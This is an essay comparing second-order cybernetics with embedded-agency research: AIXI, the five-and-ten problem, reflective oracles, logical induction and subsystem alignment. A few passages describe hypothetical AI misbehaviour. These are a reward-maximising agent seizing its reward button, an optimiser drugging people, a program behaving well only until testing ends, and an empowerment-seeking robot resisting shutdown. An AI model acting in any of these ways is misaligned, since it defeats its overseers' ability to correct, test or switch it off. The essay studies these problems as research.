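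According to von Glasersfeld's constructivism, pupils construct their knowledge even when they listen to a lecture, so the theory gives teachers no reason for or against lecturing. People often take constructivism to mean that teachers should explain less and let pupils discover more. In 2006 the psychologists Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark reviewed evidence that beginners usually learn better with explicit guidance. This evidence counts against discovery teaching but not against von Glasersfeld's theory.

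### The field today

Second-order cybernetics survives as a small field with its own institutions. The American Society for Cybernetics still exists, and the International Sociological Association has a sociocybernetics group. The journal *Cybernetics and Human Knowing* has appeared since 1992 and *Constructivist Foundations* since 2005. In 2017 Umpleby and two colleagues edited *New Horizons for Second-Order Cybernetics*, in which other researchers comment on each main article and its author replies. The systems society whose founders laughed at Mead in 1955 published Sweeting's 2025 paper about her in its proceedings.

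*Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* reproduces the science historian Günter Küppers's diagrams of citations among fifteen thinkers, including von Foerster, Maturana, Varela and Bateson. These citations kept increasing after von Foerster's laboratory closed, and he was near the centre of the network. The diagrams include only these fifteen, so they don't show whether anyone else cited the group more.

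Engineers still use the name "cybernetics". In 2013 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers renamed one of its journals *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics*, which publishes mainly on control, neural networks and machine learning. Complex-systems researchers at the Santa Fe Institute study self-organisation, as von Foerster's laboratory did in the early 1960s, but Umpleby says they rarely refer to the earlier work. He attributes this to the lack of university programmes, and says that without them people keep reinventing the main ideas.

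One visitor to Illinois reported that ten years after the laboratory closed, nobody there remembered it. In 2010 the artist Kevin Hamilton made a permanent exhibit about it for the university's genomics institute, with a mural and a small library of the laboratory's publications. Two years later the institute closed off the exhibit's end of the lobby for a private conference room and removed the library. Even Umpleby acknowledged in *Second-Order Cybernetics as a Fundamental Revolution in Science* that the term is "still not widely known" outside cybernetics and systems science.

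## How does embedded agency treat an agent that is part of its world?

Researchers in artificial intelligence came to the problem of an observer inside its own world through the theory of ideal agents, which are systems that choose actions for their results. By 2000 they had a precise version of this theory, but it put the agent outside the world it acted on. Embedded agency is the study of agents that are made of the same stuff as their environment, are smaller than it and can be changed by it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) divided the subject into four problems, none of which they claimed to have solved. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

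### The agent outside the world

In the standard picture, an agent sends an action into the environment, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number. Then the agent acts again. The clearest version is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At step k, AIXI chooses

aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_oₖrₖ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘrₘ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last step. The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum includes only programs that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards seen so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. The bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The alternating "max" and "Σ" mean that the agent picks the best action at each of its turns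 and averages over the environment's possible responses.

Suppose that AIXI looks one step ahead and that only two programs fit its history, one 10 bits long and one 12. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², so their probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent. Under the shorter program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. Under the longer one, the left button gives 0 and the right button gives 3. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, so AIXI presses left. If it gets no reward, it rules out the shorter program.

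AIXI is not computable, because no program can work out what every other program will do. It considers only computable environments, so the theory cannot represent a world that contains AIXI.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that mind and matter are separate substances. They compare it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. AIXI's rule for choosing actions is fixed, and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. A robot built on this model could predict that cutting its own power cable would make its camera go dark, but the formula would still treat it as choosing actions afterwards.

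Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain what changes when the agent is inside. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, and each of the four problems comes from a way in which she differs from Alexei:

- Decision theory: which action Emmy takes is one more fact about her world, so it is unclear what she is comparing when she compares actions.
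- Embedded world-models: her head is smaller than the world, so she can't hold an exact model of it.
- Robust delegation: she can change herself or build a successor, and needs to know that the result will still serve her goals.
- Subsystem alignment: she consists of parts, and the parts may work against each other.

### Taking the five dollars

The five-and-ten problem is the standard example for decision theory. Emmy can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and she cares only about money. Alexei would feed each action into the game, see that one pays $5 and the other $10, and take the ten. But if Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain what she will do, she can't calculate the value of the other action in the usual way. The probability of a result B given an action A is P(A and B)/P(A), which is 0/0 for an action she is certain not to take.

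Using proof instead of probability makes things worse. Suppose the agent and the universe are two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe program outputs the amount the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

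This looks safe, since the 10 is worth more. But let P be the sentence "If the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0."

1. Suppose that P has a proof. A long enough search will find it, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the 5.
2. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent hasn't taken the 10. In logic, "if a, then b" means "not a, or b", so the second half of P is true as well.
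4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this by going through the same steps.
5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P.

So P does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the 5. More time to think doesn't help, because the agent makes this mistake only if it searches long enough to find the proof. Its logic is sound, but P is true only because the agent never takes the 10. The mistake is using the "if" of logic to answer a question about what would happen.

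Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because this agent takes the 5 on finding a proof and the 10 by default. A fairer agent would act on the first proof it found for either option. If it looked for short proofs first, it would take the 10 here, because the universe's code gives a short proof that 5 pays 5 and 10 pays 10. But if the universe had the same payoffs and more complicated code that was harder to predict, this direct proof would get much longer and the misleading one would not, so the agent would find the misleading proof first.

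Emmy can avoid 0/0 by being less sure of herself and allowing that a cosmic ray could strike her circuits and make her take the other bill. But she would then judge that action by what the world would be like if her circuits had failed, when she might do other foolish things too. She could end up avoiding an action because she would take it only if she were malfunctioning.

A better remedy is to make the agent act at random occasionally. If it usually takes the 5 but picks blindly once in a hundred rounds, it will take the 10 about five times in a thousand rounds and can learn that the 10 pays more. This works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to act at random, since otherwise it could treat those rounds as a separate case. The method also gives wrong answers when other people can predict the agent. For example, suppose a candidate for a security guard job faces an interviewer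 who can read character perfectly. A single random theft may go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it, so the candidate would learn that stealing is worthwhile, even though a candidate who steals as a matter of policy won't get the job.

In a card game that shows a related difficulty, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states the probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar each time she has one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she always loses 25 cents. So she does better by following the rule she would have chosen before she saw the card. Updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes this a general principle.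 It requires the agent's earlier self to have foreseen every situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

Demski and Garrabrant accept that nobody would build a robot that picks banknotes by searching for proofs, and they don't expect future machines to fail in this way. Their point is that nobody can yet write down what a sensible agent does when it thinks about an action it won't take. The problem looks easy to us because we describe it from outside, where we have already separated the agent from the rest of the world.

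### A world too big to model

AIXI learns by ruling out programs, so the right program, or something equivalent, must be on its list. Emmy's list can't include a complete description of a world that contains her, and Bayesian learning can go badly wrong without one.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads three quarters of the time and that it lands heads one quarter of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first, and each tail divides them by three. After a hundred tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about ten, so the odds will be about 3¹⁰, or 59,000 to 1, in favour of one of the two wrong hypotheses. As the tosses continue, the learner will swing between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other forever.

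Even with a very long list, an agent can run into trouble if the world reacts to its model. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of a road still under construction, where the builders can see the map and will build the road somewhere else, so every map is wrong. The beach clean-up had the same problem, since every forecast changed the turnout enough to make the forecast false.

Games between agents who can predict each other have this structure. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs and each has the other's code. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. Even if they could predict each other perfectly, neither could settle on a choice, because one of them would always want to switch.

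### The program that does the opposite

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way out. In computing theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Theirs answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the same oracle. A query consists of a program M and a number p, and asks whether M will output 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must follow these rules:

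- If the probability is greater than p, it answers 1.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, and may choose at random.

Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half. If the oracle answers 1, the program outputs 0, and if the oracle answers 0, it outputs 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the program therefore outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

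- If x is less than ½, then 1 − x is greater than ½, so the rules require the oracle to answer 1 every time. That makes x equal to 1, which isn't less than ½.
- If x is greater than ½, then 1 − x is less than ½, so the oracle has to answer 0 every time. That makes x equal to 0, which isn't greater than ½.
- If x is exactly ½, then 1 − x is ½ too, and the rules allow any answer, including a fair coin toss.

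So x must be ½, and the program outputs 1 half the time. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that every reflective oracle has to give this answer. This answer is a fixed point, as von Foerster's eigenbehaviours were meant to be, but repetition wouldn't lead to it. An oracle that started by always answering 0 and was repeatedly corrected by the rules would alternate between always answering 1 and always answering 0, like the door buzzer.

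One program is easy to handle, but the oracle has to answer questions about all programs at once, including programs that ask about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists using a generalisation of Shizuo Kakutani's theorem. Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees a correct forecast when people respond smoothly, covers operations that return one value for each input, while Kakutani's covers operations that return a set of permitted values. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point if, roughly, the inputs form a bounded region without holes, the permitted set is never empty, any value between two permitted values is also permitted, and the sets don't change too abruptly.

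The program that does the opposite shows why these conditions matter. As x rises past ½, the required answer jumps from 1 to 0. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at ½, the jump would skip over the only solution, but the third rule permits every probability at that point, which fills the gap. For the whole oracle, the proof treats the answer probabilities for every query and the output probabilities of every program as a single point. There are infinitely many of these probabilities, so the proof needs an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem.

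With this oracle, players can reason about each other in the same way they reason about the rest of their environment. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that agents who consult it and choose the action with the best expected consequences play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, each player ends up choosing heads half the time. Classical game theory also gets this result, but it has to specify the players separately from the rest of the world, whereas here they are ordinary programs inside it.

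The oracle determines some things that one might expect the agents to work out themselves. If two drivers meet on a road with no rule about sides, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Real drivers have to find out which convention to follow, but in the theory both consult the same oracle, which already determines whether they keep left, keep right, or each choose a side at random. They can collide only if they choose at random.

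The 2015 proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no method for finding one. Leike and colleagues constructed one that is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary computer can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right answers, although nobody can tell at any point how close the guesses are. The procedure answers the first k questions to a limited precision, tests the answers by running the programs for k steps, and then extends the list.

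### Betting on mathematics

An agent with a reflective oracle still needs unlimited computing power and knows every consequence of its beliefs. But Emmy might know the exact laws of her world and still be unable to work out what they imply for tomorrow. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty, because it gives a theorem probability 1 whether or not anyone has proved it.

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) propose a standard for reasoners who are still working out what is true. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market where a share in each mathematical sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true. If the reasoner gives a sentence 50 per cent on a given day, anyone can buy or sell a share in it for 50 cents that day. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with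 a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

For example, suppose that every day the reasoner prices the claim that a different, very distant digit of pi is a 7. If it keeps setting the price at 30 cents, a trader can sell a share every day. About one in ten of these claims should be true, so the trader makes about 20 cents a share on average without knowing how to compute a single digit. To stop him, the reasoner has to move the price towards 10 cents, unless someone finds a quick way to predict the digits.

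Garrabrant and colleagues derive several good properties from this one condition. Logical inductors learn to trust true statements faster than a deductive process can prove them, learn from patterns as a scientist would, and strongly trust their own reasoning. The condition applies only in the long run, so a logical inductor's prices can be unreasonable on any particular day. The full paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), calls the method a first step towards models of agents that must reason about themselves with limited deductive ability.

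### Trusting a successor

Robust delegation is the problem of handing over a task to something more capable than oneself, which may be a later version of oneself. A driver going to an unfamiliar city plans her route but trusts her later self to choose each step sensibly once she arrives. Bayesian decision theory has trouble describing this trust because it assumes that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. Under that assumption, a driver who knows that her later self will act rationally would already know each step.

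Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to trust its successors. Suppose an agent will hand over only to a successor whose reasoning it can prove reliable, and the successor uses the same proof system. The agent then has to prove, for every sentence, that if the sentence has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. An agent that trusts its successors without such a proof may never get anything done, because each day it can leave the job to the next day's self. Researchers have avoided both problems only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good-enough result.

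The successor also needs the right goal, and people are bad at stating their goals exactly. If you pick basketball players by height alone, they will on average be worse than you expected from their height. A more thorough search can widen this gap, because the options that score best on a flawed measure include those it overrates most.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from 2015, limits the damage from optimizing an imperfect score. It starts with a set of actions that people trust on the whole and chooses at random from the fraction f that score best. If the score overstates the value of a trusted action by c on average, it overstates the value of the chosen one by at most c/f on average, because in the worst case all the error lies in the best-scoring fraction. For example, if the average error is 0.1 and the quantilizer chooses from the top hundredth of actions, the expected error is at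 most 10. A smaller f raises this limit, and the method doesn't specify where the trusted set should come from.

Letting the machine learn the goal has its own difficulties. If AIXI's programmers press a button to reward it, its best plan for getting rewards is to take control of the button. If the machine instead judged each plan by its present estimate of what people value, seizing the button would score badly. But giving people a drug that made them want only more of it might still score well, because they would then be easy to satisfy.

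### Parts with their own goals

Subsystem alignment is the problem of building one agent out of parts that don't work against it. For example, a house-building machine might create a helper to build the stairs. If the helper cares only about stairs, it may use up the timber for the roof. It has to care about the stairs as part of a house, but if it has to keep the whole house in mind, the machine hasn't divided the work.

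Designers may create such a helper without knowing it, because a search through many possible programs can find one that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Demski and Garrabrant's example is evolution, which selected for leaving descendants and produced people, who pursue many other things and sometimes use contraception. A program that understood it was being tested could also behave well until the test ended.

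Watching it for longer doesn't solve this problem in general. Suppose a program should only ever print 1, and a single 0 would be a disaster. Some short programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. As program length increases, the longest such delay grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. A closely related number is the longest time that a simple Turing machine with a given number of states can run before stopping. For five states, mathematicians proved in 2024 that it is 47,176,870 steps. For six, it exceeds a tower of fifteen tens, each the exponent of the one below. So anyone who can't read the code may have to wait longer than the age of the universe to be sure of a very short program.

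### Formal results since 2025

The most obvious way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter studied this agent, which they call joint AIXI, because people had usually assumed that it fails but nobody had proved it. They considered a world that answers each action, 0 or 1, by repeating it. They proved that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never learns this rule. Its confidence that the next reply will match keeps falling short of certainty, and the probability it gives to the whole record of replies approaches zero. For ordinary AIXI, that probability stays above a fixed positive level.

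The result is limited because it relies on a sequence of actions that Wyeth and Hutter chose to be as awkward as possible and that no computer program could generate. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. The original prediction rule gives probabilities that add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter also found that rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1 lets the agent learn every deterministic computable world, however awkward the actions. Whether anything similar holds for worlds that involve chance is an open question.

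In a group of agents, a Bayesian player can learn to predict the others only if it gave their actual strategies some probability at the start, a condition the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called a grain of truth. But the best reply to a set of strategies is often outside the set. Suppose that every strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate until some fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and to defect from then on. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is of the same kind. If you add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply can fall outside the set.

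Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to any reasonable prior over the set. They prove that Bayesian players who know the game and play it repeatedly come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. The 2016 paper had claimed a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's question, but the 2025 paper, which two of the same three authors helped write, states that the earlier paper did not fully formulate or prove the answer.

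Bayesian players who don't know the game may never learn it. For example, a player who suspects that a red button might be fatal will never press it, so they will never find out. Wyeth and colleagues therefore proved convergence for players who use Thompson sampling. These players pick one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act for a while as if it were true. All these results assume that the game is computable, that every strategy comes from the set, and that the players have unlimited computing power. The paper also constructs an agent whose consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour let it avoid planning many steps ahead.

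*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. If each agent's prior contains a grain of truth, these agents can predict each other consistently. Such an agent may also treat its own choice as evidence about the choices of similar agents. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other will make the same choice expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

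Decision theorists have long disputed whether he should reason this way. Critics reply that his choice doesn't cause the other player's, and that he gets more by defecting whatever the other does. Fallenstein and colleagues built their agents on the critics' principle, by considering what would happen if the agent's output were replaced with 0 or 1 and everything else stayed the same. Joint AIXI is closer to the other side, since its own actions change which programs it considers likely. There are now several exact models of agents that predict themselves, but they differ on what a choice is evidence for.

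### What still lacks an accepted definition

None of the four problems has an accepted formal statement, though some of their parts do. Work on world-models has gone furthest. Kalai and Lehrer's question has a precise answer for agents with unlimited computing power, and logical induction gives a precise standard for uncertainty about mathematics. No comparable theory exists for how an agent with limited resources should combine several rough models of one world, or for what should happen to its goals when the things it valued don't appear in its better models.

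In decision theory, the five-and-ten problem is precise enough to test any proposal, but researchers have not agreed on how to define what would have happened if an agent had done something its own code rules out. For delegation, researchers have proved theorems about particular methods, such as the limit on a quantilizer's error. Demski and Garrabrant say the trouble in the general case is both that a successor might be malicious and that "we don't even know what it means not to be."

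Subsystem alignment is the least formal of the four. The central worry is searches that produce other searches, and Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that "optimization" and "search" are ambiguous terms. A theory of agents inside the world would presumably need a way to identify which parts of the world count as agents. In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model in which an agent is just a group of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment. Wyeth and Hutter think this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

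## Where do second-order cybernetics and embedded agency agree and differ?

Nobody seems to have compared the two programmes by name in print. The closest attempt is an article by Fields and colleagues that compares eigenforms with two other formal models of an agent and its world. Neither of those models comes from agent foundations, the field that studies what an agent is and how a good one reasons. A comparison therefore has to start from each programme's own texts, mainly von Foerster's essays and the survey by Demski and Garrabrant.

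### The modeller inside the model

Von Foerster objected to scientists who look at the universe as if through a peephole, and Demski and Garrabrant similarly object to theories in which the agent interacts with the world as if playing a video game. All three conclude that a model of the world has to include the modeller.

Von Foerster worried that a theory without its author would be incomplete, while Demski and Garrabrant worry that an agent is too small to hold an exact model of a world that includes it. Such a model would have to include an exact model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent and leave no room for the rest of the world. Similarly, if a hundred-page notebook had to hold a full record of a room, including the notebook, copying its own pages would fill all hundred and leave no space for the rest of the room.

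An agent can still know its own rules. A program can contain a complete copy of its source code through quining, which uses one piece of text twice, as instructions and as data. The agent in the five-and-ten problem knows its own code in this way. But an agent can't hold a complete record of its own changing state. A theorist can therefore account for herself, as von Foerster demanded, in general terms but not in full detail.

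### What a mind can't see about itself

Von Foerster pointed out that we don't see a dark patch where our blind spot is. In his words, "we do not see that we do not see." He called this a second-order deficiency and said someone would have to invent a second-order therapy for it.

In embedded agency, the nearest equivalent is a world that isn't on the agent's list of hypotheses. A learner who believes that a fair coin lands heads either three quarters or one quarter of the time will never notice that the truth is missing from its list. But Demski and Garrabrant can still bound how badly such a learner predicts. Suppose a forecast loses log₂(1/p) bits when it gave probability p to what happened. A Bayesian who starts with probability π on a hypothesis loses at most log₂(1/π) bits more in total than that hypothesis does. If the learner starts with probability one half on each of its two wrong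 hypotheses, it loses at most one bit more than the better one. If a hundred tosses give 55 heads, the better hypothesis loses about 113 bits and the learner about 114, while the hypothesis that the coin is fair would have lost 100.

This quantifies von Glasersfeld's distinction between fit and match. The learner's beliefs are guaranteed to fit the tosses almost as well as the best hypothesis on its list, even if none of them matches the coin. But the learner can discover that something is wrong without having the right hypothesis. When it is nearly sure that the coin favours heads, it forecasts heads with 75 per cent probability, yet only about half of those tosses come up heads. For a simple learner, comparing its forecasts with the outcomes is a second-order therapy, much as the printed star is for the eye.

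Von Foerster also postulated that the nervous system organises itself to compute "a stable reality". Stability is too easy a standard, because a learner with only one hypothesis never changes its mind, however wrong it is.

### Circles and contradictions

Both programmes need to avoid an endless hierarchy of observers. In ordinary computing theory, type B machines can answer questions about type A machines, type C machines can answer questions about both, and no machine can answer every question about its own type. A reflective oracle replaces this hierarchy with a circle, because the machines that consult it can ask it about each other and about themselves. Von Foerster faced the same hierarchy when he considered operators that act on operators. He thought it was unnecessary and cited a 1945 paper by McCulloch, which showed that a small nerve net could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

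McCulloch thought that circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, showed that there doesn't have to be a highest value. A decision theorist would call them a defect. Someone with these preferences who holds C would pay a cent to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, ending up with what she started with and three cents less. Agent foundations researchers often judge a reasoner by whether someone could exploit it like this, and logical induction rests on a weakened version of that test.

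Second-order cybernetics and embedded agency also treat paradox differently. Von Foerster told his Paris audience that fear of paradox had kept observers out of science, and invited them to a land where people are encouraged to speak about themselves. Demski and Garrabrant treat the liar paradox as an obstacle. Neither side tolerates contradictions, since Varela's calculus is consistent, but they want different things from consistency. Varela's calculus only labels the liar sentence "autonomous", whereas a reflective oracle has to assign a probability of one half to the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts outputting 1. If a programmer imitates the oracle with a fair coin and runs that program a thousand times, she should get about 500 ones.

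Avoiding contradiction isn't enough either. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's logic is consistent, but its knowledge of itself still costs it five dollars. Including the observer can make reasoning worse, and von Foerster did not warn of this.

Second-order cybernetics and embedded agency agree most closely about systems with several observers. In his 1976 paper, von Foerster wrote that two subjects are in equilibrium when the eigenbehaviours of one generate those of the other. A Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of this sort, and agents with a reflective oracle reach one. Von Foerster saw in this "the origin of ethics". Game theory gives a reason to be cautious about that claim, because two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma are also in equilibrium, though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

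### Who draws the line around the agent?

For von Foerster, the observer decides where a system ends. Demski and Garrabrant find the same freedom in how an agent defines itself. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, one of them might think it controls both bodies or only its own, depending on where it draws the boundary around "yourself". They add that theorists who have separated an agent from its problem have already done "most of the work".

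Some physicists face the same question. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) calls rejecting the detached observer a cornerstone of second-order cybernetics, and asks whether a given line between observer and observed really leaves the observer inside the world. It draws on John von Neumann's point that if the line can go anywhere, the observer must obey the same laws as everything else. In 2014 the computer scientist Luke Schaeffer constructed a grid world that illustrates this. In it, the right setting of the surrounding cells can produce any change to a finite block of cells. The controller and the controlled are both made of cells, and a theorist can move the line between them freely.

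If someone has to draw the line around an agent, von Foerster would say that the agent is partly that person's invention. Demski and Garrabrant consider a similar answer to their problem about actions not taken, and reply that "'Counterfactuals are subjective, invented by the agent' doesn't dissolve the mystery." I think they are right, because calling counterfactuals an invention doesn't explain what people do when they choose ten dollars over five. A mapmaker can choose to draw contour lines every ten metres, but the terrain determines where they go. Kauffman comes closer to this view than von Foerster did. He says in *Eigenforms* that treating objects as tokens for behaviour does not deny an underlying reality that is their source.

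### The scientist and the specimen

The observer whom von Foerster includes in the system is the cybernetician, whereas Emmy, the embedded agent, is a character whom two theorists describe from outside. They recognise this, and ask whether they are fooling themselves by the way they set up their problems. They also find the same difficulty in Emmy's own reasoning. Each hypothesis she considers describes a world from no particular point of view, so she needs a further hypothesis about where she is in that world, much as a town map needs a "You are here" marker.

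A finished theory of embedded agents would apply to the people who wrote it, since they are also made of parts and smaller than their world. But it could do so without mentioning them, just as a theory of digestion applies to the physiologist who wrote it. Demski and Garrabrant come closer to second-order cybernetics under Pask's definition, which asks observers to state their own purposes. At the end of their survey, they say that they present the problems as an intellectual puzzle and not as a plan for making AI safe, and they explain why they think curiosity makes it easier to notice flaws in their own concepts.

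The two programmes also had different aims in including the observer. Von Foerster drew conclusions about reality and how to live. He once divided people into discoverers, who would become astronomers and engineers, and inventors, who would become therapists and poets. Demski and Garrabrant ask what it would mean for their example agent, Emmy, to choose well, whatever her goals are.

His ethical imperative shows how far apart this puts them. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined "empowerment", a quantity close to his "number of choices". In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings an agent could bring about in a given number of steps. In one step, a robot on an open tiled floor can stay put or move to any of four neighbouring tiles, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it has only three outcomes,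 or about 1.6 bits, so a robot that tries to keep its empowerment high will leave corners. This definition avoids the problem of the menu with ten soups because it counts only outcomes the robot can tell apart.

But a robot without power has only one possible outcome, or zero bits, so the same rule gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off. The rule sounds generous when a therapist uses it to give her clients more choices, but a machine using it to increase its own choices is a standard worry in AI safety. Von Foerster's later wording, which refers to the *total* number of choices, is safer. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues tried something similar with an assistant that raised its user's empowerment without guessing the user's goal, and reported that it helped people land a simulated spacecraft.

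### Is embedded agency any easier to test?

Embedded agency can be criticized on much the same grounds as second-order cybernetics, because nobody can build AIXI or a reflective oracle, and no measurement could show that Löb's theorem is false.

Embedded agency's theorems state what follows if certain conditions hold. Mathematicians can check the proofs, and Wyeth and colleagues found that the 2016 paper on the grain of truth had not fully proved its claim. An observation can't refute such a theorem, though it can show that a machine doesn't meet the conditions. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer comes nearest to practical use, because engineers could compare its limit on the average error with the results of many trials. A larger error would show that they had misjudged how far their score overrates trusted actions, but the theorem doesn't include a method for estimating this.

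Demski and Garrabrant answer such complaints in three ways. They compare themselves to a computer scientist who builds an abstract model that nobody would ever run, but that explains something that also affects practical programs. They say their concern is that AI developers are working with the wrong basic concepts, and that they are not predicting particular failures, such as a robot that is "bad at counterfactuals". They also compare their work to science, which starts from confusion, rather than to engineering, which starts from what a system has to do.

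To illustrate the point about failures, they cite a 2018 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of their institute. In it, people want to send a rocket to the moon without knowing Newton's mechanics, and researchers study an imaginary cannonball that circles the earth forever. Nobody intends to fire the cannonball, but anyone who can't explain its path isn't ready to aim a rocket. The dialogue is a good defence of idealised problems. But Newton's theory also gives the cannonball's speed, about 7.9 kilometres per second near the ground, which is close to the speed of satellites in low orbits, and embedded agency has not yet produced a number that can be checked in this way.

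Refusing to predict failures also makes the theory harder to test, because a well-behaved AI system doesn't count against it. Demski and Garrabrant do make one claim that could prove false, which is that researchers are unlikely to resolve all these difficulties by default while making AI more capable. But they don't say how anyone would recognise that this had happened, and they concede in a footnote that evolution built human brains by brute force without understanding any of it. They doubt whether people could be confident in such systems, not whether anyone could build them, so the success of large-scale training doesn't refute them.

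Embedded agency has a set of problems that a proposal can get wrong, which von Foerster's theory of objects lacked. If a proposed rule for choosing takes five dollars instead of ten in the five-and-ten problem, the rule has failed. No comparable case exists for COORD, von Foerster's operator for how a child comes to have objects. Testing rules on such problems is limited, however, because it relies on people's judgement. Everyone agrees about the ten dollars, but decision theorists disagree about what to do in a prisoner's dilemma against one's twin, so that problem can't settle which of their theories is right.

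Researchers can also run experiments on programs that they can't run on people. Moore and Angluin showed how much easier it is to learn how a machine behaves if one can return it to its starting state, and a computer program is easy to reset and copy. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own behaviour, then trained a second model on records of what the first had done. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it had some access to itself beyond its visible behaviour. The advantage didn't extend to more complex tasks. The experiment could have had the opposite result, so it tests a claim related to von Foerster's, that only the creature itself has access to its own operations, and it does so without requiring a solution to the five-and-ten problem.

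### Observers in recent theories of agency

Several recent papers include an observer in their definition of agency. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) ask whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot is an agent, and argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. They argue that each property earlier writers thought essential to agency depends on the frame. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, for example, proposed in 2009 that an agent must be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions and have its own norms.

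A heated house shows why agency could plausibly depend on the frame of reference. If we draw the system's boundary around the thermostat, the thermostat acts on the heater. If we draw it around the house, the house keeps itself warm, and if we include the resident, the goal is hers. Because this relativity claim concerns a specific property, it is much easier to assess than von Foerster's claim about order in general. But a science of agency would also need rules like Einstein's for converting between frames, so that someone who knew a system's score in one frame could work out something about its score in another.

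*Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues, 2025) builds explicitly on second-order cybernetics. Its minimal observer has a boundary, sets of internal states, inputs and outputs, and rules for the next state and the output. The observer's actions must also affect its later inputs. Apart from the boundary and this feedback, it is the type of machine that Moore studied in 1956. A thermostat qualifies. Its two states, "on" and "off", only record whether the air was cold or hot at its last reading. An electron doesn't qualify, because no internal mechanism updates it in response to measured inputs.

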